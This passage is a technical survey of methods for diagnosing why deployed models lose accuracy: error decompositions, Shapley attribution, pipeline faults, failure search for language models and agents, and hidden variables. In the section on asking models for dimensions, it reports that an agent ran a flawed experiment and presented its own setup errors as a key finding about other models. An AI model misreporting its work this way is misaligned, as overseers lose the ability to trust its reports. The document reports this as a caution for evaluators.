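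### Dividing the drop between X shift and Y|X shift

The pedestrian detector's error rose from 7% to 17% when night driving became more common and pedestrians became harder to detect at night. The increase in night driving accounted for 6 or 9 of the 10 points, depending on which change came first in the calculation. Cai and colleagues avoid choosing an order by measuring the Y|X shift on a third distribution, which contains the inputs common to source and deployment.

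Let p(x) and q(x) describe how common each input is in the source and deployment data, and let R₁(x) and R₂(x) be the model's error rates on that input in each. The effect of a Y|X shift on one input is R₂(x) − R₁(x). An analyst can calculate this only for inputs that occur in both datasets, so the shared distribution should favour inputs that are common in both. Cai and colleagues use

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

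If an input x never occurs in one of the datasets, s(x) is zero. If x is much more common in one dataset than in the other, s(x) is roughly proportional to the smaller of its two frequencies.

The total change in error is then the sum of three terms, where "average over s" means the average error on the shared distribution:

1. **X shift from source to shared inputs:** average of R₁ over s − average of R₁ over p.
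2. **Y|X shift:** average of R₂ over s − average of R₁ over s.
3. **X shift from shared to deployment inputs:** average of R₂ over q − average of R₂ over s.

When the terms are added, both averages over s cancel, leaving the deployment error minus the source error.

For the detector, x can be the time of day. Night images make up 10% of the source data and 40% of the deployment data, so their value of s is 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.08. For day images it is 0.9 × 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.36. Night images therefore make up 0.08 / 0.44 ≈ 18% of the shared distribution.

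| Inputs | Error rates | Average error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source (10% night) | Source | 7.0% | |
| Shared (18% night) | Source | 8.6% | +1.6 |
| Shared (18% night) | Deployment | 10.5% | +1.8 |
| Deployment (40% night) | Deployment | 17.0% | +6.5 |

The change in mix accounts for about 8.2 points and the harder nights for 1.8. Another definition of the shared distribution would give slightly different figures, though Cai and colleagues report that in practice their conclusions were not very sensitive to this choice. They also warn against reading much into how the X shift divides between its two terms.

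Nobody can write down p(x) and q(x) for photographs or long patient records. Cai and colleagues instead train a second classifier to tell which dataset an input came from. With equal amounts of data from each, its estimated probability that x came from deployment is

π(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Multiplying this by p(x) gives the formula for s(x). An analyst can therefore weight each source example by π(x) and each deployment example by 1 − π(x), so that both datasets represent the shared distribution. Examples get more weight when they resemble the other dataset. A night image from the detector's source data has a weight of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and a day image has 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. If one dataset is larger, the analyst has to correct the weights for the difference in size.

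### From the three terms to a repair

Cai and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. They trained it on people in West Virginia, where it was 70% accurate, and its accuracy fell to 61% in Maryland. The Y|X term accounted for 6.3 points of the drop, with a standard error of about 1 point. The two X terms accounted for 0.8 and 1.4 points, with standard errors of about 0.7, so the X shift may have contributed little.

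A large Y|X term suggests looking for a variable that the model lacks, which here was education. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left it out. People in Maryland tend to have more education, and education affects employment, so two people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having a job in the two states. A new model trained on West Virginia data with education included was 70% accurate in Maryland. Cai and colleagues point out that adding a variable can often cost less than collecting enough data in the new place to train a model there. But the three terms didn't identify education as the missing variable, so an analyst who didn't know how the researchers had built the example would have had to think of it.

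In two other tests, the model was trained on data that overrepresented people aged 25 or under, then used on the general population.

| Training data | Source to shared inputs | Change in labels | Shared to deployment inputs | Repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people up to 25 | 0.2 points | 0.0 points | 17.2 points | Collect data on all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people up to 25 | 2.0 points | 0.3 points | 5.2 points | Reweight existing data | 69% to 80% |

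A large final term means that the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source data, so the usual remedy is to collect more of them. A large first term means that hard cases already in the source data are more common in deployment, and reweighting those cases may be enough. This is only a rough guide. In the second test, the final term was the largest, but reweighting worked well because the training data included some people of every age.

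The classifier that separates the datasets can also help identify which dimension shifted. In the test with only young people, Cai and colleagues found that the classifier relied most on age. This method works best when one recorded variable dominates the shift. However, the variable that best separates two datasets, such as a scanner's serial number, may have no effect on the model's errors.

The split between X and Y|X shift depends on how the analyst describes the inputs. Cai and colleagues compared two models that classify land use from satellite images, using each model's internal features as x. For an ordinary model, X shift accounted for nearly all of the 7.4-point drop in accuracy, and the Y|X term was zero. The other model was trained to make source and deployment images hard to tell apart by their features. It lost about as much accuracy on the same images, but its X shift terms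 totaled only 1.7 points and its Y|X term was 5.3. Training had made the two datasets' features more alike, but similar features now corresponded to different land uses.

The method needs labels from deployment and enough overlap between the datasets. If a hospital model moves from adults to newborns, the two datasets may have no similar patients on which to compare error rates. The method also applies only to averages over individual cases, so it can't decompose an F1 score or the error rate of the worst group.

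### Dividing the drop among several mechanisms

An X shift can involve dozens of variables, and a team may want to know which ones matter. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides the performance drop among the mechanisms that produce the data, such as the one that determines patients' ages or the one that determines blood pressure at a given age. It does this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

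Suppose a model is 90% accurate on source data, but would be 86% accurate if only P(X) changed, 80% if only P(Y|X) changed, and 74% if both changed. The Shapley value of each change is its effect on accuracy, averaged over the two orders in which the changes could be made.

| Order of changes | Effect of P(X) | Effect of the relation between input and label |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) first | 86 − 90 = −4 | 74 − 86 = −12 |
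| P(X) second | 74 − 80 = −6 | 80 − 90 = −10 |
| Average | −5 | −11 |

The shares add up to the drop of 16 points. Separately, the two changes would lower performance by 4 and 10 points. The remaining 2 points come from their combination, and the Shapley value splits them equally between the two changes. A mechanism that hasn't changed gets a share of zero, and one whose change improved performance gets a positive share.

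With more mechanisms, the calculation averages each one's effect over every order in which they could change. Ten mechanisms, each either changed or unchanged, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so analysts use approximations for long lists.

Most of these combinations never occur. No hospital's patients match the deployment data in age and the source data in everything else. Zhang, Singh and colleagues simulate them by reweighting the source data. If people over 80 make up 10% of source patients and 20% of deployment patients, each source patient over 80 counts double and every other source patient counts 80/90 as much. To change several mechanisms at once, the analyst multiplies their weights. Classifiers estimate the weights, as in the method of Cai and colleagues, and the analyst needs labels from both datasets to estimate how the relation between inputs and labels has changed. Reweighting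 can't create patients who are missing from the source data, so every kind of case in deployment must also occur there.

The method also needs a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others. The same data and the same drop can have different explanations. Suppose a model predicts y as half of x. In one world, y has an average of 1 and x equals y plus random noise. In another, x has an average of 1 and y equals x plus the same amount of noise. If the average of the variable that comes first rises from 1 to 3, the model's mean squared error rises by

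(1 − 0.5)² × (3² − 1²) = 2

in both worlds. The first should blame the mechanism for y, as when an outbreak makes a disease more common. The second should blame the mechanism for x, as when a smoking ban changes people's habits. Data alone generally can't establish which way the influence runs, so somebody who understands the subject has to draw the graph.

A graph also narrows down the possible sources of a performance drop. If deployment patients are older, their blood pressure, laboratory results and medication will differ too. An analyst who compared each variable separately might attribute part of the drop to each one. With a graph, the analyst can instead check whether these other variables have changed among patients of the same age. If they haven't, the analyst can attribute the whole drop to age.

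Zhang, Singh and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on patients from four hospitals in the American Midwest, after removing some of the older ones to create a known shift, and applied it to patients from four hospitals in the South. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, worsened by 0.0366. The method attributed 29.5% of the drop in performance to age. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data then reduced the drop by 36.6%, and worked better than retraining on a merged dataset or on the 250 available Southern patients alone.

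The researchers created the shift in age themselves, so this is a fair test of whether the method can find it. Nobody knows the true causes of the other 70%, so the test can't show whether the method assigned that part correctly. The causal graph came partly from earlier research that used algorithms to infer causes from the same hospital database, and it may contain mistakes. The method also assumes that the graph includes every relevant variable. If education were missing from a graph of employment, its effect would appear as a change in how the recorded variables influence employment.

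### Changed populations and broken pipelines

A recorded value depends on both the person and the software that records it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which customers will cancel, based partly on how much each has listened recently. If recorded listening falls sharply, customers may be losing interest, in which case more of them will cancel. Or a database join may have failed, so that the software couldn't match some customers to their listening records and filled in zeros. Those customers are listening as much as ever and are no more likely to cancel.

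The two events can produce identical inputs, and the labels that would distinguish them arrive weeks later. Leest and colleagues tested two common ways to estimate a model's performance without waiting for labels.

Reweighting gives more weight to labelled source customers who resemble the current ones. It assumes customers with the same recorded inputs are as likely to cancel as before. Optimal transport matches each current customer to a source customer, keeping the total change in inputs as small as possible, and copies the source customer's label. It assumes the inputs have changed but the outcomes haven't.

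The table shows the error in the estimated F1 score, averaged over 30 simulations. In the first scenario, more customers had low activity. In the second, a failed join set activity to zero for a random half of customers.

| What happened | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers changed their behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
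| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption was right, but did worse than assuming no change when its assumption was wrong. Neither did well when both events happened together.

An example with invented numbers shows why reweighting fails after a broken join. Suppose that 10% of source customers have no activity and 60% of these cancel, while 5% of the others cancel. The overall cancellation rate is 10.5%. After a join fails for a random half of customers, 55% of all customers have a recorded activity of zero. Reweighting applies the 60% rate to all of them and predicts an overall rate of 0.55 × 60% + 0.45 × 5% ≈ 35%. The true rate is still 10.5%, because most of the customers with zeros are active. The cancellation rate among customers with a recorded zero has dropped from 60% to 15%. A decomposition of the recorded data would therefore show a Y|X shift, although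 no customer's behaviour had changed.

Optimal transport makes the opposite mistake. When customers actually listen less, it matches many of them to active source customers and assigns them those customers' "stayed" labels.

Leest and colleagues' remedy is to record what the software did as well as the values it produced. For the streaming service, it would work like this:

1. The software logs whether each join succeeded, how old each stored summary was, and which version of the code produced each value.
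2. When the log shows a fault, engineers reproduce it in labelled source data. If the join failed for half of current customers, they set the activity of a random half of source customers to zero.
3. They reweight the source customers to match the current ones, using only information that the fault didn't affect, such as payment method. If the join failed at random, they can also use the activity of customers whose records joined correctly.
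4. They run the model on the altered data and compare its predictions with the known labels.

Repeating the last step without the fault estimates how much a repair would help. That estimate can be more useful than the size of the fault. In a twelve-week simulation with five faults, a join failed for a large share of customers in week 6, but fixing it would have improved performance only slightly. A changed payment code did more damage that week. In week 12, refreshing an outdated summary of listening activity would have lowered the F1 score.

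Across several datasets, reproducing both the fault and the population change usually gave the best estimates. When data were missing from the streaming service's records, this approach had an average error in F1 of 0.07, compared with 0.10 for reweighting and 0.16 for optimal transport. But for a model of loan defaults, assuming no change in F1 was slightly more accurate when data were missing. Leest and colleagues introduced all the faults themselves and mostly assumed that engineers had identified them. When they introduced four faults at once and withheld some from the method, its estimates got worse with each fault withheld.

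Reweighting also can't reproduce a population change that the unaffected variables don't reflect. For example, if customers of a given age and country now listen less than they used to, and the fault has corrupted every record of listening, reweighting by age and country won't reproduce that decline.

### From a mechanism to an event

All of these methods attribute a performance drop to recorded variables or mechanisms. If age accounts for 29.5% of the drop, someone still has to work out why the patients are older. Perhaps a nearby nursing home opened, a children's ward closed, or the hospital began sending younger patients elsewhere. A nursing home would bring older patients for years, whereas a temporary transfer policy might not require a new model.

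Sometimes no good candidate cause can be found. In week 8 of the streaming simulation, the model's performance collapsed and the estimates did not show it. The collapse was already present in the original data, so the faults that Leest and colleagues had introduced weren't responsible. The cancellation rate had nearly doubled since the week before, and they could not establish why. Someone who worked at the company at the time might have known of a reason, such as a price rise or a rival's offer. Teams in the 2025 focus groups sought this kind of knowledge when they asked analysts about marketing campaigns and supply problems.

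A proposed cause should also match when and where performance dropped and what changed in the data. Suppose a doctor thinks that the new policy of ordering more lactate tests has worsened the sepsis model's performance. If so, false alarms should have increased when the policy took effect, mainly on the wards that adopted it. Doctors should be ordering the test more often for patients in the same condition, and a Shapley calculation should attribute most of the drop to this change. If false alarms had already increased on every ward a month earlier, the team should look for another cause.

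## Language models and agents

The conditions that could affect performance are much harder to list for a language model than for a pedestrian detector, which receives images from a camera and has one task. People can type anything into a language model, and the same model may write code, translate letters and answer medical questions. The conditions are even harder to list for agents, because agents work through a task in several steps and use tools such as a web browser or a command line.

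Language models often have no fixed population to compare the test data with, because nobody can count next month's requests the way a hospital can count its patients by age. As Vafa and colleagues pointed out, users choose what to ask partly based on what they think the model can do. Improving the model can therefore change its inputs.

Many requests also have no single correct answer. Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) sorted the errors of a system that answers biomedical questions in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*. In the largest group, about a dozen of the 27 errors, the answer didn't match the reference answer word for word. Some of these may have been good answers that the scoring rule rejected, in which case a change in phrasing would look like a drop in performance.

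An agent's own actions also affect what it encounters next. The probability of a complete run is

P(run) = P(task) × product over steps of [P(action | history) × P(result | history, action)].

Users determine the first factor, the model determines the actions, and the tools and environment determine the results. Two models given the same task can therefore soon face different inputs. An agent that deletes an important file in its third step spends the rest of the run in a damaged project that a more careful agent would not encounter. Small differences in per-step accuracy also compound. If an agent gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes 37% of its tasks. At 98% per step, it finishes 13%.

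### Dimensions with measured effects

The wording and format of a prompt can greatly affect performance. *CASPER* includes tests of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python software projects. The agent consisted of a language model, Devstral Small 2, and a program that ran the model's commands. The program's developers had rewritten the instructions for submitting finished work, and the agent solved 56.4% of the problems with the old wording and 50.6% with the new. This drop could be due to chance, because the margin of error is about 6 points if the two runs are treated as independent samples. Comparing the runs problem by problem would be more precise.

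A second change had a much larger effect. A newer version of the program replaced a strict text format for commands with explicit tool calls, and the share solved rose from 37.8% to 62.4%. The new version also dropped a rule that each reply must contain exactly one command, so it's unclear which part of the change helped. For comparison, replacing Devstral with a different model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in the older version added only 7 points.

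The environment can have an even larger effect. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs of the video game Slay the Spire at the base difficulty but 17% at the hardest. The game is nearly ten years old, so models have learned a lot about it from their training data. Researchers also tested models on the sequel, released in 2026, to see whether this familiarity explained the scores. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, but that setting is easier than the original's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity.

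The best model can depend on the type of task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on an index of maths benchmarks but scored 164 on the software engineering index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Task length can also affect performance. In Repantis and colleagues' linked-table questions, error rates differed sharply between long and short chains of lookups.

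Language is another candidate. In one of the datasets that Chirkova and colleagues analysed, a model had to rewrite toxic sentences politely, and one type of error was answering in English when the sentence was in Russian. This is one way language can cause a failure, but measuring its effect would require error rates for comparable tasks in both languages. Measuring the effect of dialect would require a similar comparison, with the content of each request kept the same.

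### Searching for failures

A slice discovery method for classifiers can group only the errors that a test set contains. For a language model, a program can write new questions to look for more errors. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this in five steps.

1. The program starts with questions from an existing benchmark and chooses between two kinds of search. A broad search asks another language model to write questions on topics unlike those already covered. A narrow search makes small changes to one question, such as replacing a name or a number.
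2. The question-writing model uses web searches and Python code to establish the correct answer. The program then puts the question to the model under test and checks its answer.
3. For each failure, a language model describes how the answer differs from the correct one.
4. The program embeds the question and this description together, then clusters the results. Embedding only the questions would tend to group them by topic, even if the model failed in different ways.
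5. A language model words the failure mode, a pattern that the errors in a cluster share. It sees a few failures from the centre of the cluster and some from the edge, each paired with the most similar question that the model got right.

The last step helps keep the description from being too broad. Suppose a cluster contains questions about the number of days between two dates. If the model fails whenever the period includes 29 February and succeeds on similar questions when it doesn't, "leap years" is a better name for the problem than "dates".

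To decide which question to vary next, the program gives each one the priority

failure rate of its variants + β × √(ln(parent's visits) / question's visits),

where the parent is the question from which it came, a visit is an attempt to write a new variant, and β controls how much the search favours questions it has rarely tried. Suppose that β is 1 and the parent has 20 visits. A question with 6 failures among 10 variants has a priority of about 1.15. A question with 1 failure among 2 variants has a priority of about 1.72, so the program would try it first, even though its failure rate is lower.

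Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, starting from five benchmarks. For four of the models, they compared the resulting clusters with clusters of errors from the benchmarks themselves.

| Model | Clusters from benchmarks | Average size | Clusters from ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60.3 | 19 | 12.6 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25.0 | 18 | 10.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114.0 | 11 | 13.6 |
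| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30.3 | 10 | 10.8 |

For Llama, the clusters contained about 240 errors in both cases, but ProbeLLM's errors formed 19 groups instead of 4, so having more errors to cluster doesn't explain the difference. The broad search is designed to look for new topics, so more groups are expected, and some may reflect the same weakness in different subjects.

Many of the errors ProbeLLM found fitted no pattern. Its noise rate, apparently the share of errors outside every cluster, was 37% on Llama, compared with 61% and 77% for two earlier methods. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet its rate was 51%, so many of the errors it finds may still be isolated mistakes.

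The models got between 31% and 90% of the generated questions wrong, depending on the model and the starting benchmark. These figures don't estimate how often the models fail in use, because the search concentrates on questions similar to earlier failures. In newer generations of the GPT and Mistral models, the failures moved into narrower subjects, such as hyperfine splitting, a small effect in atomic physics. Such failures would matter to a company selling software to physicists, but probably not to one running a travel website.

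The method also works only for questions with answers that a program can check, which excludes most writing and advice. In the main tests, GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, described the errors and graded the answers, so an error in its reference answer could be counted as a failure of the model being tested. Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers confirmed that the questions were good and the grading was reliable. Each question that exposed a failure cost less than $0.10. Training models on 150 to 200 of the failures improved their performance on similar questions without reducing their scores on general benchmarks.

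### Errors in generated text

Chirkova and colleagues' method can handle text that has no single correct wording, and it needs no new questions. It uses a language model to explain the most important problem in each low-scoring output. The language model then processes these explanations one at a time, matching each to an existing error type or adding a new one. This produces a list of error types with counts.

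To test the explanations, the researchers labelled 297 errors from 12 datasets, including translation, school maths and question answering. The best models identified the same problem as the human annotator about two-thirds of the time (66.3% for GPT-4o and 68.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, a difference well within the margin of error). The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did so 30.7% of the time.

Another language model judged whether each explanation matched the annotator's. In a check on 50 examples, strong models agreed with a person's verdict 85% to 90% of the time. The annotators skipped outputs with several problems and those they lacked the expertise to judge, so the method may do worse on ordinary outputs. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may explain errors better. But the errors came from fairly weak models, and a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to explain.

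The counts are useful for deciding which errors to read first, but, as with the snow images, they don't show how often the system succeeds under the same condition. The list also omits wrong answers that received high scores. A fluent summary with an invented detail, for example, might never reach the model that looks for problems.

### Retesting after a change

A team that replaces a model or edits a prompt needs to know which kinds of task the system now does worse. Replacing Devstral with Kimi K2 Thinking raised the share of problems solved from 56.4% to 63.4%, but *CASPER* found that performance fell in 13 of 52 slices. After the switch to tool calls, the overall share rose by almost 25 percentage points, but performance fell in 12 of 60 slices.

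The slices came from logs of the agent's behaviour. A program assigned each step to a stage, such as reading code, editing it or running tests. It then calculated measures such as the share of the right files that the agent edited, and how far the agent moved between stages from one step to the next. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters candidate groupings and keeps the best, looked for slices in which the agent behaved similarly and mostly had the same outcome.

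After a change, the method runs the new version on a few problems from each slice and uses the logs to predict which slices have got worse. A team can then retest those slices first. This worked better than testing slices in random order for all four changes studied, two to the model and two to the prompt. However, the researchers balanced the test so that half the slices had got worse. In practice, far fewer may get worse, and a team would probably have a better plan than random order.

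Some of the 13 declines may be due to chance. The slices had between 5 and 19 problems, and a single additional failure could be enough to count a slice as worse. If the old version solved all 10 problems in a slice, and each had a 5% chance of failing when the same version was rerun, the slice would have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of appearing to get worse. Choosing slices for their consistent results makes such false declines more likely, because a slice with no failures can't improve. Running both versions several times would help separate real declines from chance.

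A slice based on behaviour also doesn't identify a dimension by itself. If an agent keeps switching between editing and testing, the cause could be a vague bug report, a missing test or an unfamiliar programming library. Someone has to read the problems in the slice to find the cause, then test that explanation on new problems.

### Usage records

Records of real conversations can show what people use a model for, which a benchmark can't. But they also contain private information, so analysts need a way to study them without reading them. Anthropic's Clio system does this with language models. One model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details, software clusters the summaries, and a model names each cluster. Analysts see a cluster's name and size only if it includes enough different users.

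Comparing the clusters with a test set can reveal tasks, languages and subjects that the test set lacks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, named after a US database of occupations, similarly suggests sorting AI companies' records of their own staff's usage into activities such as writing code for an experiment or deciding which experiment to run next.

The most common uses of a language model may not cause the most failures. Suppose 10% of conversations are about spreadsheet formulas and 1% are about translating medical letters. If the model fails in 2% of the spreadsheet conversations and 30% of the medical ones, spreadsheets add 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate and medical letters add 0.3. A team that looked only at the number of conversations would test spreadsheets first.

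The records usually lack the ground truth needed to calculate these failure rates. A user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up, and a user who accepts a wrong translation may never find out. Users who get bad results on one kind of task may also stop asking for it, so a serious weakness can shrink its own cluster. A team therefore has to grade a sample from each cluster, with suitable permission, or write similar test cases.

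A system that hides clusters with few users to protect their privacy may also hide the speakers of a rare dialect, however badly the model serves them. Lowering the minimum number of users would reveal more of these groups but protect them less. Asking speakers of the dialect to write test questions avoids the problem.

### Benchmarks and real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared benchmark scores with performance on its own staff's work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of experiments. Mantell and Stewart write that each model received roughly the information a new employee would have, and its own workspace and Google account. The models had one attempt at each task, with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye,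 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work.

In a November test of newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two companies' leading models were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

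A different mix of tasks could produce this pattern without either model getting worse at anything. Suppose model A scores 90% on well-defined tasks and 50% on open-ended ones, while model B scores 75% and 65%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, both score 70%. In a job where 90% of the tasks are open-ended, A scores 54% and B scores 66%.

The October results give some support to this explanation, because the models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. When Epoch AI asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and supplied many examples of its style, the model produced a cluttered chart, whereas a human designer made a simple one. But open-ended tasks also tend to involve more background material, vaguer instructions and stricter human grading, and the 17-point difference doesn't show which of these conditions matters.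 Researchers could test this by giving the models the same task with clear and vague instructions, or with and without the background material.

The size of the difference is also uncertain. If the gap between two models typically varied by 25 points from one task to another, an average over 11 tasks would have a margin of error of about 17 points. The choice of tasks affects the average too. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. This keeps the test difficult, but the average then reflects the work models still struggle with rather than everything Epoch AI's staff do.

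Other tests of professional work can rank the same models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as law, biology and chip design, but describes the model as bad at software engineering. "Real work" is therefore too broad to serve as a dimension. A law firm would learn more from the results on legal tasks, and even more from testing the models on its own documents.

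### Asking a language model for dimensions

Language models can also suggest conditions to test. In Zhang and colleagues' work on object detection, a language model's own list of likely difficulties accounted for most of the method's success. A list of plausible conditions may still omit the one that matters, so it also has to be broad.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, measured this with puzzles that have many valid answers. In one, the model sees a view of some stacked blocks from above and has to propose every arrangement that would produce it. In another, it has to find every causal graph that fits the results of a set of experiments. A program knows all the valid answers, so it can calculate

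recovery = number of different valid answers found / number of valid answers.

The model usually gets as many attempts as there are valid answers. The table shows recovery for three models that were strong in 2025.

| Puzzle | Valid answers | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 27 | 98.8% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| Blocks | 125 | 75.2% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| Causal graphs | 160 | 71.2% | 72.4% | 57.7% |
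| Logical rules, hardest level | Varies | 48.0% | 47.4% | 36.5% |

On the two larger sets of blocks and graphs, every answer was valid, so the models missed some valid answers only because they repeated others. Picking at random 160 times from the 160 valid graphs, with replacement, would find about 63% of them (1 − (159/160)¹⁶⁰). The models did about as well, although they could apparently refer to their earlier answers and so could have avoided every repeat. On the logical rules, they also proposed many invalid answers.

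The models tended to give simple answers. In one test with logical rules, none of seven models found any valid rule with more than three operators, such as "and" or "not". Making the sampling more random or tripling the number of attempts didn't reliably help. Asking for answers at each level of complexity in turn improved recovery for four of the seven models but reduced it for the others, including DeepSeek-R1, whose recovery fell from 26% to 6%.

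Conditions that affect a deployed model are less tidy than these puzzles, and nobody has a complete list to check the answers against. A similar preference for simplicity would still produce lists that include "night" and "rain" but omit "headlights reflected on a wet road". A team could ask separately for single conditions and for combinations, or go through the parts of the system with HAZOP guide words. It could also combine lists from several models and from people, since a second list helps only if it contains different ideas.

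More recent models may cover more of the possibilities, but the evidence from late 2026 is indirect. In the November test, Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. In the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A team that lets an agent both propose and test dimensions should therefore check the agent's test set-up before accepting its explanation.

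## Missing variables and missing cases

Sometimes the condition that reduces a model's accuracy is missing from the data, because a variable that affects the outcome wasn't recorded or some kinds of cases weren't included. Comparing source and deployment data can still show that performance has dropped, but someone has to work out what is missing and how to get it.

### How a hidden variable causes a Y|X shift

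Let X be the recorded inputs, Y the outcome, and C a variable that nobody recorded. The probability of the outcome for a given X is an average over the values of C:

P(Y|X) = sum over c of P(Y|X, c) × P(c|X).

Take a group of people with identical recorded inputs. The outcome has a probability of 0.8 for those with c = 1 and 0.3 for those with c = 0. If 90% of the group have c = 1 in the source data but only 20% do in deployment, then

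source: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

deployment: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40.

The recorded inputs and the effect of C on the outcome are unchanged, but the data show a large Y|X shift. A model that predicts the outcome for everyone in this group is right 75% of the time in the source data and 40% in deployment.

If someone recorded C, the model could predict that the outcome will occur for people with c = 1 and that it won't for everyone else. It would be right 79% of the time in the source data and 72% in deployment. Recording C turns the Y|X shift into an X shift, because C becomes an input and c = 1 is rarer in deployment. This works only if the probabilities 0.8 and 0.3 hold in both the source data and deployment.

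The type of shift depends on what the hidden variable influences. A hidden variable produces an X shift if it affects the outcome only through the recorded inputs, and a label shift if it affects the outcome, which then affects the inputs (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025, *When Shift Happens*). They think hidden variables usually affect both inputs and outcome directly, in which case every type of shift can occur at once.

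A hidden variable can reverse the relation that a model learns. Suppose y = x + 6 in one town, where x is 1, 2 or 3, and y = x − 4 in another, where x is 5, 6 or 7. In both towns y rises by 1 for each unit of x, but a single line fitted to all six points slopes downwards, at about −1.1. In a similar simulation by Reddy and colleagues, giving the model the average and spread of x in each place recovered the correct direction. Adding a recorded variable related to the hidden one improved the predictions further.

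In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models on 16 tabular datasets and found that those using every recorded variable did better in new places than those using only causes of the outcome. Some researchers recommend using only direct causes because the relation between an outcome and its causes should be the same everywhere, but that argument requires a complete set of causes. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the extra variables help by standing in for hidden ones. A stand-in can fail, though, as orders for lactate tests do when a hospital changes its testing policy.

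### The Puerto Rico income model

Cai and colleagues traced a drop in accuracy to a missing education variable that they had removed themselves. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) did not know in advance which variable was missing and had to find it. They trained a model on census data from 20,000 people in California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model's accuracy was 10.3 percentage points lower in Puerto Rico, and Y|X shift accounted for 89% of the drop.

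With 4,000 labelled cases from Puerto Rico, they looked for the kinds of people for whom the relation between inputs and income differed most:

1. They weighted the cases from both places towards the inputs that the two had in common.
2. They trained one model on the weighted Californian data and another on the weighted Puerto Rican data.
3. For each person, they calculated the difference between the two models' predictions.
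4. They trained a shallow decision tree, which sorts people with a few yes-or-no rules, to predict where this difference was large.

The tree picked out women aged 31 or over who had a college education, worked about 35 to 49 hours a week, and had jobs in fields such as management, finance, law and education. The researchers reasoned that these jobs require a lot of communication, and that most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. The dataset had no language variable, so they went back to the original census survey and added each person's English proficiency. With this variable included, the accuracy loss fell from 10.3 points to 2.1.

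The algorithm could not have found the language variable by itself, because the tree could split people only by the nine variables in the dataset. The researchers also needed a clue, since California and Puerto Rico differ in many ways, including their job markets and cost of living. The occupations in the tree led them to language. When they repeated the analysis with a neural network, the clue was less clear, because the main rules concerned sex, age, working hours and education and did not list occupations.

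Adding English proficiency as a variable improved the results in Puerto Rico for all 22 types of algorithm that Liu and colleagues tested. But it made no significant difference when they applied the Californian models to South Dakota. A variable can explain a shift only if its distribution differs between the two places, and South Dakota probably differs from California mainly in other ways. A team would therefore have to repeat the search for missing variables in each new place.

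The improvement also doesn't prove that language causes the difference in income. Limited English is much more common in Puerto Rico than in California, so the variable could partly be a proxy for Puerto Rico's lower wages. This may not matter for prediction, but it would matter to someone using the result to decide whether language lessons would raise incomes. Liu and colleagues describe the case study as an illustration rather than a rigorous analysis.

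Hidden variables are probably common in data of this kind. Liu and colleagues compared places and years in census and traffic data and found that Y|X shifts were the most prevalent type. The conference version, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, examined 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, so it excluded all the cases in which a model transferred well. One passage attributes most of the drop to Y|X shift in 80% of these pairs, and another puts the figure at 87%. Hidden variables are less of a problem in images, because the pixels usually contain most of what a person needs to label them.

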